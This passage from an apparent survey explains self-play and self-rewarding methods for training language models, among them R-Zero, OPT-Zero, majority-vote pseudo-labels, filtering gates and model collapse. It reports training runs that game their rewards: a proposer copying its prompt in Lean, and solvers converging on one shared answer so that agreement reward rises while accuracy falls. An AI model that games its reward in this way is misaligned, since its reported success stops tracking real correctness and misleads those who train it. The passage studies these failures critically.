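*CompassPlay* had the higher average on all eight benchmarks. The gain on coding is small but consistent across seeds. On mathematics, the variation between seeds is as large as the gain, so three runs are too few to show whether the gain is real. Computing the extra gradients also takes time, and at 69 GPU hours *CompassPlay* led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The table also supports the earlier doubt about the difficulty reward, since Absolute Zero did no better on mathematics than training the solver alone.

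With the reference set, the method now needs outside data. The 32 problems that people chose help determine which skills are worth practising, while running Python still determines which answers are right. A wrong worked solution in the set might therefore lead the proposer towards less useful tasks, but it wouldn't put a wrong answer into the solver's training. The only way to notice that the solver was practising less useful tasks would be a held-out evaluation on skills that the reference set leaves out.

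The researchers also tried a version without outside solutions, for proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. This is the version that learned to copy its prompt, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were close copies. Lean accepts proofs of renamed theorems, so the verifier couldn't prevent the copying. The novelty factor kept the copy rate below 0.5% from iteration 60. In one run of each, the corrected method needed 2,787 GPU hours to prove as many target theorems as the difficulty reward had in 4,652.

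### Difficulty control in optimisation problems

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to business problems such as planning production or staffing. In its method, OPT-Zero, the proposer writes a description of a problem in words, the matching equations, and code to solve them. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, computes the best value from the equations. The solver gets only the description and must write its own equations and code.

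OPT-Zero controls difficulty mainly by selecting tasks after the proposer has written them. The solver attempts each valid problem several times, and the program discards any that it always or never solves. It labels the rest hard if the pass rate is at most 25%, medium up to 75%, and easy above that. The solver's practice is 50% hard problems, 30% medium and 20% easy. The labels change as the solver improves, and when the pool is full, easy problems are removed first. The proposer's reward depends on the structure of a problem, such as how many constraints it has and how they share variables. The target for this structure is based on the medium problems, so it rises with the solver's ability.

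Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for StepORLM, which trained on 50,000 annotated examples. On the benchmark of complex linear programs, OPT-Zero scored 58.6% and StepORLM scored 77.5%. When the proposer was not trained, OPT-Zero's average fell to 75.1%, a much larger drop than in Absolute Zero. But Jiang and colleagues also train the proposer to write correct equations and code, which is direct practice for the solver's job.

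The verifier checks less here than in Absolute Zero, where the question is the program itself. Gurobi solves the proposer's equations but can't check whether they match the description. Suppose a workshop has 42 hours, each desk takes 4 hours, and each earns £30. The workshop can finish ten desks and earn £300. If the proposer's equations leave out the requirement that desks be whole, Gurobi solves them correctly but returns the wrong answer to the described problem, 10.5 desks and £315.

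A wrong answer key does harm when the solver sometimes makes the same mistake. If the solver makes it in two of eight attempts, the problem counts as hard and enters the group that supplies half of the practice. Training then rewards the solver for a wrong answer, in this case one that involves selling half a desk.

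## A model that sets problems and supplies the answers: R-Zero

Absolute Zero gets its answer keys by running code, which limits it to problems whose answers a program can determine. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems written in words, with no outside source of answers. One model writes the problems, a second model (the solver) attempts each of them several times, and the solver's most common answer becomes the answer key. This key is called a pseudo-label, and the reward for matching it is called a self-consistency reward. Models trained this way have improved, but some later collapsed.

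### Two copies of one model

The proposer, which the paper calls the Challenger, and the solver start as copies of one pretrained model. They train in turns, and each iteration has four steps:

1. The proposer writes questions and the solver makes several attempts at each. The proposer trains for five steps on a reward that depends on how far those attempts agree.
2. The proposer writes a large set of new questions.
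3. The solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and a data gate keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5| − repetition penalty

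A question scores 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. A penalty is then subtracted, equal to the share of the batch with similar wording. For example, a question that is one of 32 near-copies in a batch of 128 loses 0.25.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with the lower bound from Bae and colleagues, but that bound fails when the penalty on drift is as weak as R-Zero's (0.01).

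In Absolute Zero, p is a true pass rate, but in R-Zero it measures only agreement among the solver's answers, so an ambiguous question can earn the proposer as much reward as a hard one. Suppose the proposer asks how many natural numbers are less than 10. The answer is 9 or 10, depending on whether 0 counts as a natural number. If the solver's answers split evenly between the two, the proposer earns the full reward and the question passes the gate, although neither answer should be used as the key.

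### How voting amplifies a tendency

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the solver is right with probability q on each of five independent attempts. The majority is right if at least three attempts are, which has the probability

q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)²

The majority is right 68% of the time if q is 60%, but only 32% of the time if q is 40%. With nine votes, these figures become 73% and 27%, so extra votes make the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

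Real mathematics problems have many possible answers, which usually helps the correct one win the vote. A correct answer that appears in 40% of attempts will usually win if the wrong answers differ from one another. It loses if a shared mistake, such as counting 1 as a prime, leads more than 40% of attempts to the same wrong answer.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect on a single problem. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let m be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty on drift. The best model under the current reward would give that answer the probability

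new m = m × e^(1/β) ÷ (m × e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real gradient step produces only part of this increase. He and colleagues state a theorem that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Those two assumptions don't quite guarantee convergence to 1, because a probability can keep rising forever and still level off at 80%. But the probability rises whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

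### Scores and labels by iteration

R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 points on general reasoning. The table follows the mathematics score and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels through four iterations, for the normal method and for a version in which one model fills both roles:

| Solver steps | Maths, two models (%) | Correct labels (%) | Maths, one model (%) | Correct labels (%) |
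|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

When the two-model version reached its best score, fewer than half of its labels were right. These accuracies rely on Google's Gemini as the judge. In another check, on 200 questions from each of the first three iterations, 79%, 69% and 63% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers. Both judges can be wrong, so the exact levels are uncertain, but accuracy fell steeply in both checks.

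The labels got worse mainly because the questions got harder. Judged by GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first iteration got 59% of that iteration's questions right, but only 47% of the third iteration's. The solver itself improved with training. On the first iteration's questions, the untrained model scored 48% and the solver from the third iteration scored 61%.

With one shared model, the score fell from the second iteration on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

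Smaller models also declined earlier. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the collapse, and suggest a loss of variety as another cause. But the comparison doesn't rule out wrong labels as the main cause, because label accuracy was similar for both sizes at every stage and fewer errors may be enough to make the smaller model decline.

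R-Zero can still be useful where some answers are available. In one comparison, training on R-Zero's own data gave an average score of 44.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for human-labelled problems and 45.7% for a mixture. Training with R-Zero first and then on labelled problems worked better than mixing the two. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 2.35 points higher than training on labelled problems alone.

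### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Training can also collapse when the questions aren't written by a model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing mathematics problems but withheld the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for each attempt whose answer matched the most common one. Unlike R-Zero, which fixes its labels before the solver trains, this method takes a new vote at every step.

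On two of the three training sets, the best test results matched those of training with true answers. The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. When the model trained on DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. During the collapse, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. It wrote almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training for more than two passes over the MATH problems had a similar result.

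If a model answers 0 to every question, all 32 of its attempts agree, so each earns the full reward whatever the question. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer pushes the model to change its answer.

R-Zero's gate would reject those questions because more than seven of the ten answers agree. R-Zero's scores still fell, and measuring how much protection the gate and the reward each provide would require an experiment that varies them separately.

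Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with true answers to find when performance peaks. This preserves the gains, but the decision to stop then depends on answers from outside the model.

### Other internal rewards

A model can also earn a reward for being confident, without any voting. He and colleagues compared five internal rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, with separate tuning for each reward:

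| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement on the final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

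The product is higher for short answers because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of 0.00003. He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probability instead, which removes this bias but creates one towards repetition. If the model adds 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.999 to the first ten, the geometric mean of the probabilities rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. This average is the trajectory-level reward in the last row, which led to repetition.

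They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of attempts and penalty on drift. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. They describe eventual collapse as inevitable when confidence does not match correctness.

He and colleagues also found limits to this claim. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong, probably because such training changes the model less broadly. They therefore recommend internal rewards for adapting a model to a small set of test problems.

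In another experiment, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident. Yet training on any one of six problems whose high-reward answers were mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Those two were the same ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so the result shows that transfer is possible but not how common it is.

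Whether self-generated rewards work also depends on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that these rewards improved Qwen models in mathematics and science, where their pretraining was strong. They did not improve Llama models, or Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles. The method did work on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after further pretraining on mathematics, followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Success with Qwen is therefore poor evidence that voting will work with a model that has less relevant training.

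### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The theorem about the majority answer applies to one problem at a time, but a training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this summing is why voting works as well as it does. In most of the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and the total damage depends on whether many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

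The sum of 100 errors of length 1 has a length of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 if they all point the same way. Correct gradients partly share a direction, so in a large batch their sum can become larger than the sum of unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues measure misdirection, the sideways part of the voting update divided by the length of the true update. Let ε be the share of wrong labels and B the number of problems in the batch. Let ρ be the average alignment between the correct gradients of two problems, and ρₑ the same for the errors, where 0 means unrelated. If errors and correct gradients have similar lengths, then

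misdirection² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

With 30% wrong labels and ρ = 0.022, close to a value the researchers measured, this gives:

| Batch size | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, errors as aligned as correct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

The researchers compared voting with true answers on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. The expected updates from the two methods pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, and the errors from voting were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The update from voting should still have made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

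The researchers also reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, which left the shared direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it. This fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, since answering 0 to everything is an error that all problems share. The batches in Shafayat's experiments also had only 16 problems, while Wilson and colleagues found that the shared direction starts to dominate at about 40 to 50 problems per batch.

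Despite the agreement between the two updates, training on true answers still gave better final results than voting, which mainly made single attempts more reliable. The comparison of updates also leaves out problems on which the model's attempts were all correct or all wrong, because true rewards give no gradient there. Voting can still push the model towards a wrong answer on a problem it never solves.

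The problems in this study also came from an existing dataset. R-Zero's proposer instead searches for questions that split the votes, and its questions grow more alike, so the errors may be more correlated than they were in the study.

### Labels that improve with training

R-Zero selects questions the solver is unsure about, so many of its labels come from narrow votes. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyRL, a method that instead accepts the most certain labels first. It uses 2,000 easy problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without, all from an existing dataset.

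The model first trains with GRPO on the easy problems. It then attempts each hard problem twice and accepts the answer as a pseudo-label if both attempts agree. For some of the others, the model reviews its conflicting answers and chooses one, provided they don't vary too much. It then trains on the easy problems and the newly labeled ones together, and returns to the remaining problems in the next round.

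In EasyRL, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the hard problems rose over three rounds. This is consistent with the falling accuracy in R-Zero, because EasyRL's problems stay the same while the model improves, whereas R-Zero's proposer keeps writing harder ones. R-Zero's solver also improved when tested on a fixed set of questions.

On five mathematics benchmarks, EasyRL raised the average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.5% to 50.6%. GRPO reached 43.3% with the 2,000 labelled problems and 49.5% with true answers to all 20,000. EasyRL's 1.1-point lead over full supervision equals about one question on AIME and one on AMC, another set of competition problems, so the two methods are roughly equal. EasyRL's gain on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was much smaller, from 21.4% to 24.9%.

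When EasyRL did not select reliable labels, the average score over six benchmarks fell by 5.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the initial training on easy problems lowered the average by 2.0 and 3.5 points, respectively. EasyRL therefore needs a supply of well-posed problems, some true answers, and a model that is usually right when its attempts agree.

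### A few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's proposer but adds a small pool of questions and answers from people. The pool has about 2,300 or 11,600 examples, which is 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000. Each time it writes a question, the proposer is given between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on both human and model-written questions, and the program keeps those with a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7.

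The purpose is to stop the proposer from drifting into a narrow range of questions. In a run of R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of adjacent words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct pairs. They also became harder for the starting model, which the researchers attribute to the questions' length rather than to deeper reasoning. With R-Few, variety and length stayed stable.

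The scores are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, answers taken from documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

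For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the human data beat General-Reasoner, but its whole lead came from AMC. The two were almost exactly equal on the other eight benchmarks combined, which is still a strong result with so little human data. For the smaller model, General-Reasoner stayed well ahead of R-Few. SPICE was also slightly ahead, although its figures come from a separate paper.

When the researchers drew the human examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. How the examples help is less clear, because they both guide the proposer's questions and give the solver thousands of correct answers. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the 11,600 examples alone, so it doesn't show how much the model-written questions add.

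## Which safeguard prevents collapse: an experiment on filtering and reward

In R-Zero, the questions, the answer keys and the model all change together, so its decline doesn't show which part failed. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separately varied the rewards and the filter on new problems. Self-play stayed stable under every reward they tested when the filter was strict, but without a strict filter, training on Python programs collapsed under every reward.

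### Two rewards and a data gate

The design follows Absolute Zero. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, fills both roles. As proposer it writes a Python function, an input and the output it expects, and as solver it predicts the output. Each role has two possible rewards:

| Role | Reward based on true outputs | Reward based on the model's own claims |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output, otherwise 0 | The share of 16 attempts that give the same answer |
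| Proposer | 1 minus the share of 8 attempts that match the interpreter's output | 1 minus the share of 8 attempts that match the output the proposer expected |

If 12 of the solver's 16 attempts give 9 and the other four give 6, the self-consistency reward is 0.75 for each 9 and 0.25 for each 6, regardless of which answer is correct.

The data gate is a separate switch. When it is on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs without an error and gives the same output twice. When it is off, every response in a readable format enters. The gate checks only the tasks, not the solver's answers. A solver trained on agreement therefore never receives the interpreter's output, even though the interpreter has run every program it trains on.

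Python itself might cause a collapse. The model already knows the language from pretraining, some programs have no single correct output, and running code can be unreliable. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 3), MUL(x, y)) gives 8 when x is 2 and y is 4. Every valid expression gives a single whole number, so a collapse here can't come from ambiguous outputs or a noisy interpreter. The researchers also say that the language removes the influence of pretraining, but this is less convincing because the model scored 53% before the experiment's training began and was already familiar with names such as ADD and MAX.

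| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python (%) | Artificial language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 71 | 61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Own claims | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Own claims | True outputs | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
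| Own claims | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

With the gate on, rewarding true answers instead of agreement added only four points on Python. With the gate off, all four runs ended far below the untrained model. The same split appeared on two other tests, finding an input for a given output and writing code. Pu and colleagues did not run the eighth combination, which would have kept the gate on and paired a proposer that relies on its own claims with a solver rewarded for true outputs.

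### Two routes to collapse

To follow the collapse, the researchers tracked the gap between the internal reward and true accuracy:

gap = average self-consistency reward − share of answers that are correct

If the solver gives the same wrong answer in every attempt at every task, the reward is 1 and the accuracy is 0, so the gap between them is 1. In the Python runs with an agreement reward and no gate, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, and the reward alone would have made these runs look nearly perfect.

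Under the agreement reward, faulty tasks earned more than sound ones after the solver had settled on a shared answer, because the solver could easily repeat that answer on a task with no clear solution. Faulty tasks therefore didn't earn the low rewards that we might expect to limit their harm.

The solvers rewarded for true outputs failed in another way. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, the display of decimal numbers, or the order in which Python stores a set. If a program turns a set of words into a list, the order can differ from run to run, so a sensible answer may be scored as wrong. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall from 14% to below 1%. The proposer and solver share weights, so training the proposer may also have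 damaged the solver.

The proposer's reward may have made this worse. The paper gives it as 1 minus the solver's accuracy, with no exception for tasks the solver never solves, so a program with an unpredictable output can earn the maximum. The usual difficulty reward, as *CompassPlay* describes it, is zero for tasks the solver never solves, which removes much of the incentive to write unpredictable programs. The finding that no reward is sufficient without the gate therefore applies only to the rewards tested here, and a run with the usual exception would be useful.

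In the artificial language, solvers rewarded for true outputs did not collapse even without the gate. The interpreter can't produce an ambiguous output, so the gate has little left to filter. The solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so rewarding agreement can harm a model even when every question has one clear answer. Each score comes from 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points. The drop to 18% is much too large to be chance, but the gains with the gate on amount to only 10 to 15 questions.

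### Why a better-informed proposer did more harm

Two of the ungated Python runs differed only in the proposer's reward. Both rewarded the solver for agreement among its own attempts, and the run that used the true outputs in the proposer's reward collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with access to the true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that the solver's attempts come to agree most quickly on such programs.

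The reward formulas suggest another explanation. Suppose a program returns 77 and the solver usually answers 78. A proposer scored against the interpreter gets a high reward for this task because the solver is wrong. The solver then trains on more tasks of this kind, and the agreement reward strengthens its mistake each time. A proposer scored against its own expectations may make the same mistake and expect 78. The task then seems easy for the solver, so the proposer gets little reward and proposes other tasks. In this account, the proposer scored against the interpreter does harm because it is good at finding errors that the solver's reward can't correct.

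With the gate on, training with the same two rewards reached 67%, so the combination isn't harmful in itself. The evidence for the paradox also comes from only one pair of Python runs. In the artificial language, the run with the informed proposer ended at 38% and the other at 18%. This is the opposite of what the paradox's name suggests, although the final scores don't show which run fell faster.

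### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tested a gate that lets some faulty programs through. They used the version in which both rewards depend on the model's own claims. Each program that failed the check had a fixed probability of being admitted, and they tested settings from 0% to 100%.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20% but dropped to 0.4% at 40%. The average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level at a leak of 40% and fell below it only at 70%.

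With a strict gate, training raised the wider average from about 31% to 62%. With a 40% leak, it ended at 33%, so nearly all of the gain was lost. Pu and colleagues describe this result as still near the baseline, which understates the damage. A developer who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have missed both the lost gain and the total failure on the task the model was practising.

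The leak rate is the chance that a faulty program gets into the pool, not the share of the pool that is faulty. Suppose the proposer writes 80 sound programs and 20 faulty ones. A 40% leak rate admits 8 faulty programs alongside the 80 sound ones, so 9% of the new tasks are faulty. If the proposer drifts until it writes 20 sound programs and 80 faulty ones, the same leak rate admits 32 faulty programs, or 62% of the new tasks. A constant leak rate can therefore do increasing damage. The researchers use this feedback to explain why training collapsed at error rates it might survive on a fixed set of problems.

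They compare their result with the theorem in *Rate or Fate?*, which says that errors in a verifier reverse learning only when J is below zero. With a 40% leak, the gate's J is 0.6. But the theorem is about a verifier that marks answers, while this gate admits questions and the reward comes from agreement. The comparison therefore shows that a positive J for the gate doesn't guarantee safety, but not that the theorem's threshold is wrong.

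A 5% leak from the very beginning did almost no harm, but accuracy fell sharply in a run where the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and leaked 5% afterwards. Accuracy in that run followed the strict run until step 400, then fell to 42.0% at step 450, against 67.4% for the strict run. At step 500 the scores were 48.1% and 68.6%. The paper does not explain why the later leak had a different result from the early one. The difference may be due to variation between runs, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would settle this.

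### How far the result carries

The main comparison is convincing for this system because the difference between 67% and less than 1% is far too large to be ordinary variation. But it comes from one group, one 4-billion-parameter model and two tasks with short answers. The gated runs learned even when the solver's reward had no connection to the truth, so the experiment only partly supports the claim in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which cites it as evidence that collapse is the default when either the gate or the reward fails.

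It is less certain whether they would have kept learning. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable setting declined only after longer training. A gate that admits only sound questions does not protect against a mistake that most of the solver's attempts share, so longer runs might still decline, but more slowly.

The gate also needs an interpreter that can run each problem. No program can run a mathematics problem written in words twice to check that it has a single answer, so R-Zero has to filter by how much the solver's own answers agree, which can let ambiguous questions through. The experiment supports checking problems with an outside rule where one exists, but it offers little help in subjects without one.

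Even a strict gate does not keep new problems coming. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. The researchers attribute this to a requirement that tasks match the solver's level, though their formal description of the gate omits that requirement. In the run with true rewards throughout, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly as the model reused old tasks, and stalled after about 440 steps. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, much as R-Few does with human examples. Jiang and colleagues use the filter itself to protect variety, by limiting how many problems in the pool may share the same type, goal, and numbers of variables and constraints.

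### Training on earlier models' output

A model can also deteriorate without any reward, by learning from text that an earlier model wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse. At first the model loses rare events, and later its output barely resembles the original data. The main cause is that any finite sample leaves something out, which the next model can't recover.

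A normal distribution shows the effect. Draw 100 numbers from one with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (99/100) × old variance

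The expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, so about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average variance, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the variance in each run still tends to zero. Similarly, if a number is repeatedly multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its expected value stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves only 75% of it. Most runs shrink, and a few very large ones keep the average from falling.

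The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. Suresh and colleagues also studied a simple model of word frequencies, in which a word that occurs c times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). For a word that occurs 10 times, this bound is 63% after 10 rounds and 10% after 100. For one that occurs 1,000 times, the bound is still above 99.9% after 100 rounds. In large datasets, common words are therefore safe for much longer than rare ones.

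Language models add their own errors to this sampling loss. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

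### Keeping the original data

The best-known reply starts from the fact that developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the test loss rose. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. The loss still rose, but more slowly, when they replaced the data with larger and larger synthetic sets, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

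They also proved this difference for linear regression. If new data replace old, each round adds about the same error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the original examples limit how far each new fit can drift, and the bound on the error added in round i shrinks like 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

The experiments had a few weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, and the models trained on them had at most 125 million parameters. Models that generated faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data and lost details such as glasses.

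*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, though the two appear to conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over many generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether synthetic data leave an extra error that more data won't remove. A model can have a bounded error and still be worse than one trained on real data alone, which *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes as a known drawback of accumulation.

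Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this a collapse, and the other called it evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all earlier data after each round, which they have little reason to do. They still consider the loss of rare data a serious threat. Two of the paper's four authors, including Schaeffer, also worked on the accumulation study, so it is better read as an argument for one side.

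*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that a model trained only on synthetic data can remain accurate if the sample grows fast enough. When a model repeatedly estimates the mean of a distribution with variance 1 from 100 samples, the expected squared error reaches 1 after 100 rounds. Doubling the sample size every round keeps the error below 0.02, but after 20 doublings the model needs about 105 million samples. If the estimates are biased, the sample must grow even faster.

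The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on newly generated textbooks had a notably higher loss. A rephrased page keeps much of what its human author wrote, which may explain the difference. The study covers only one generation, so it can't show how errors would build up over several.

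Keeping old data did not prevent collapse in Pu's experiment. The ungated runs collapsed even though the pool, which started with 32 seed tasks, held up to 16,384. When the solver is rewarded only for agreeing with itself, old self-play tasks don't correct its errors the way human-written text on old web pages can.

A filter can supply that correction if it is accurate enough. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on filtered synthetic data in linear regression, and finds that the benefit depends on the amount of data and on the filter's bias and strictness. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result that biased selection speeds up the loss of variety. Pu's gate has a mild bias of this kind. It rejects almost any program that rolls dice or shuffles cards, so the model gets hardly any practice with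 such programs.

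## A model that grades its own open-ended answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

Majority voting works only when a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers. Two good letters of complaint may not share a single sentence, so a program can't count matching answers. A language model can grade such answers instead, much as Llama rated web pages for FineWeb-Edu. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers during training. An ordinary reward model stays fixed while the main model trains. They hoped that a model grading itself would get better at grading as its answers improved.

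### Training on the best and worst answers

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. Each later round had four steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of existing ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and a program averages the grades.
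4. The program pairs the best answer with the worst, and the model trains on these pairs.

The grading prompt awards points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. An answer earns the fourth point only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the rubric favours a certain style. In the main runs, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts that the model in training answered, but Yuan and colleagues report that the model in training could write them too.

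The model learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(best) ÷ p₀(best)) − ln(p(worst) ÷ p₀(worst))])

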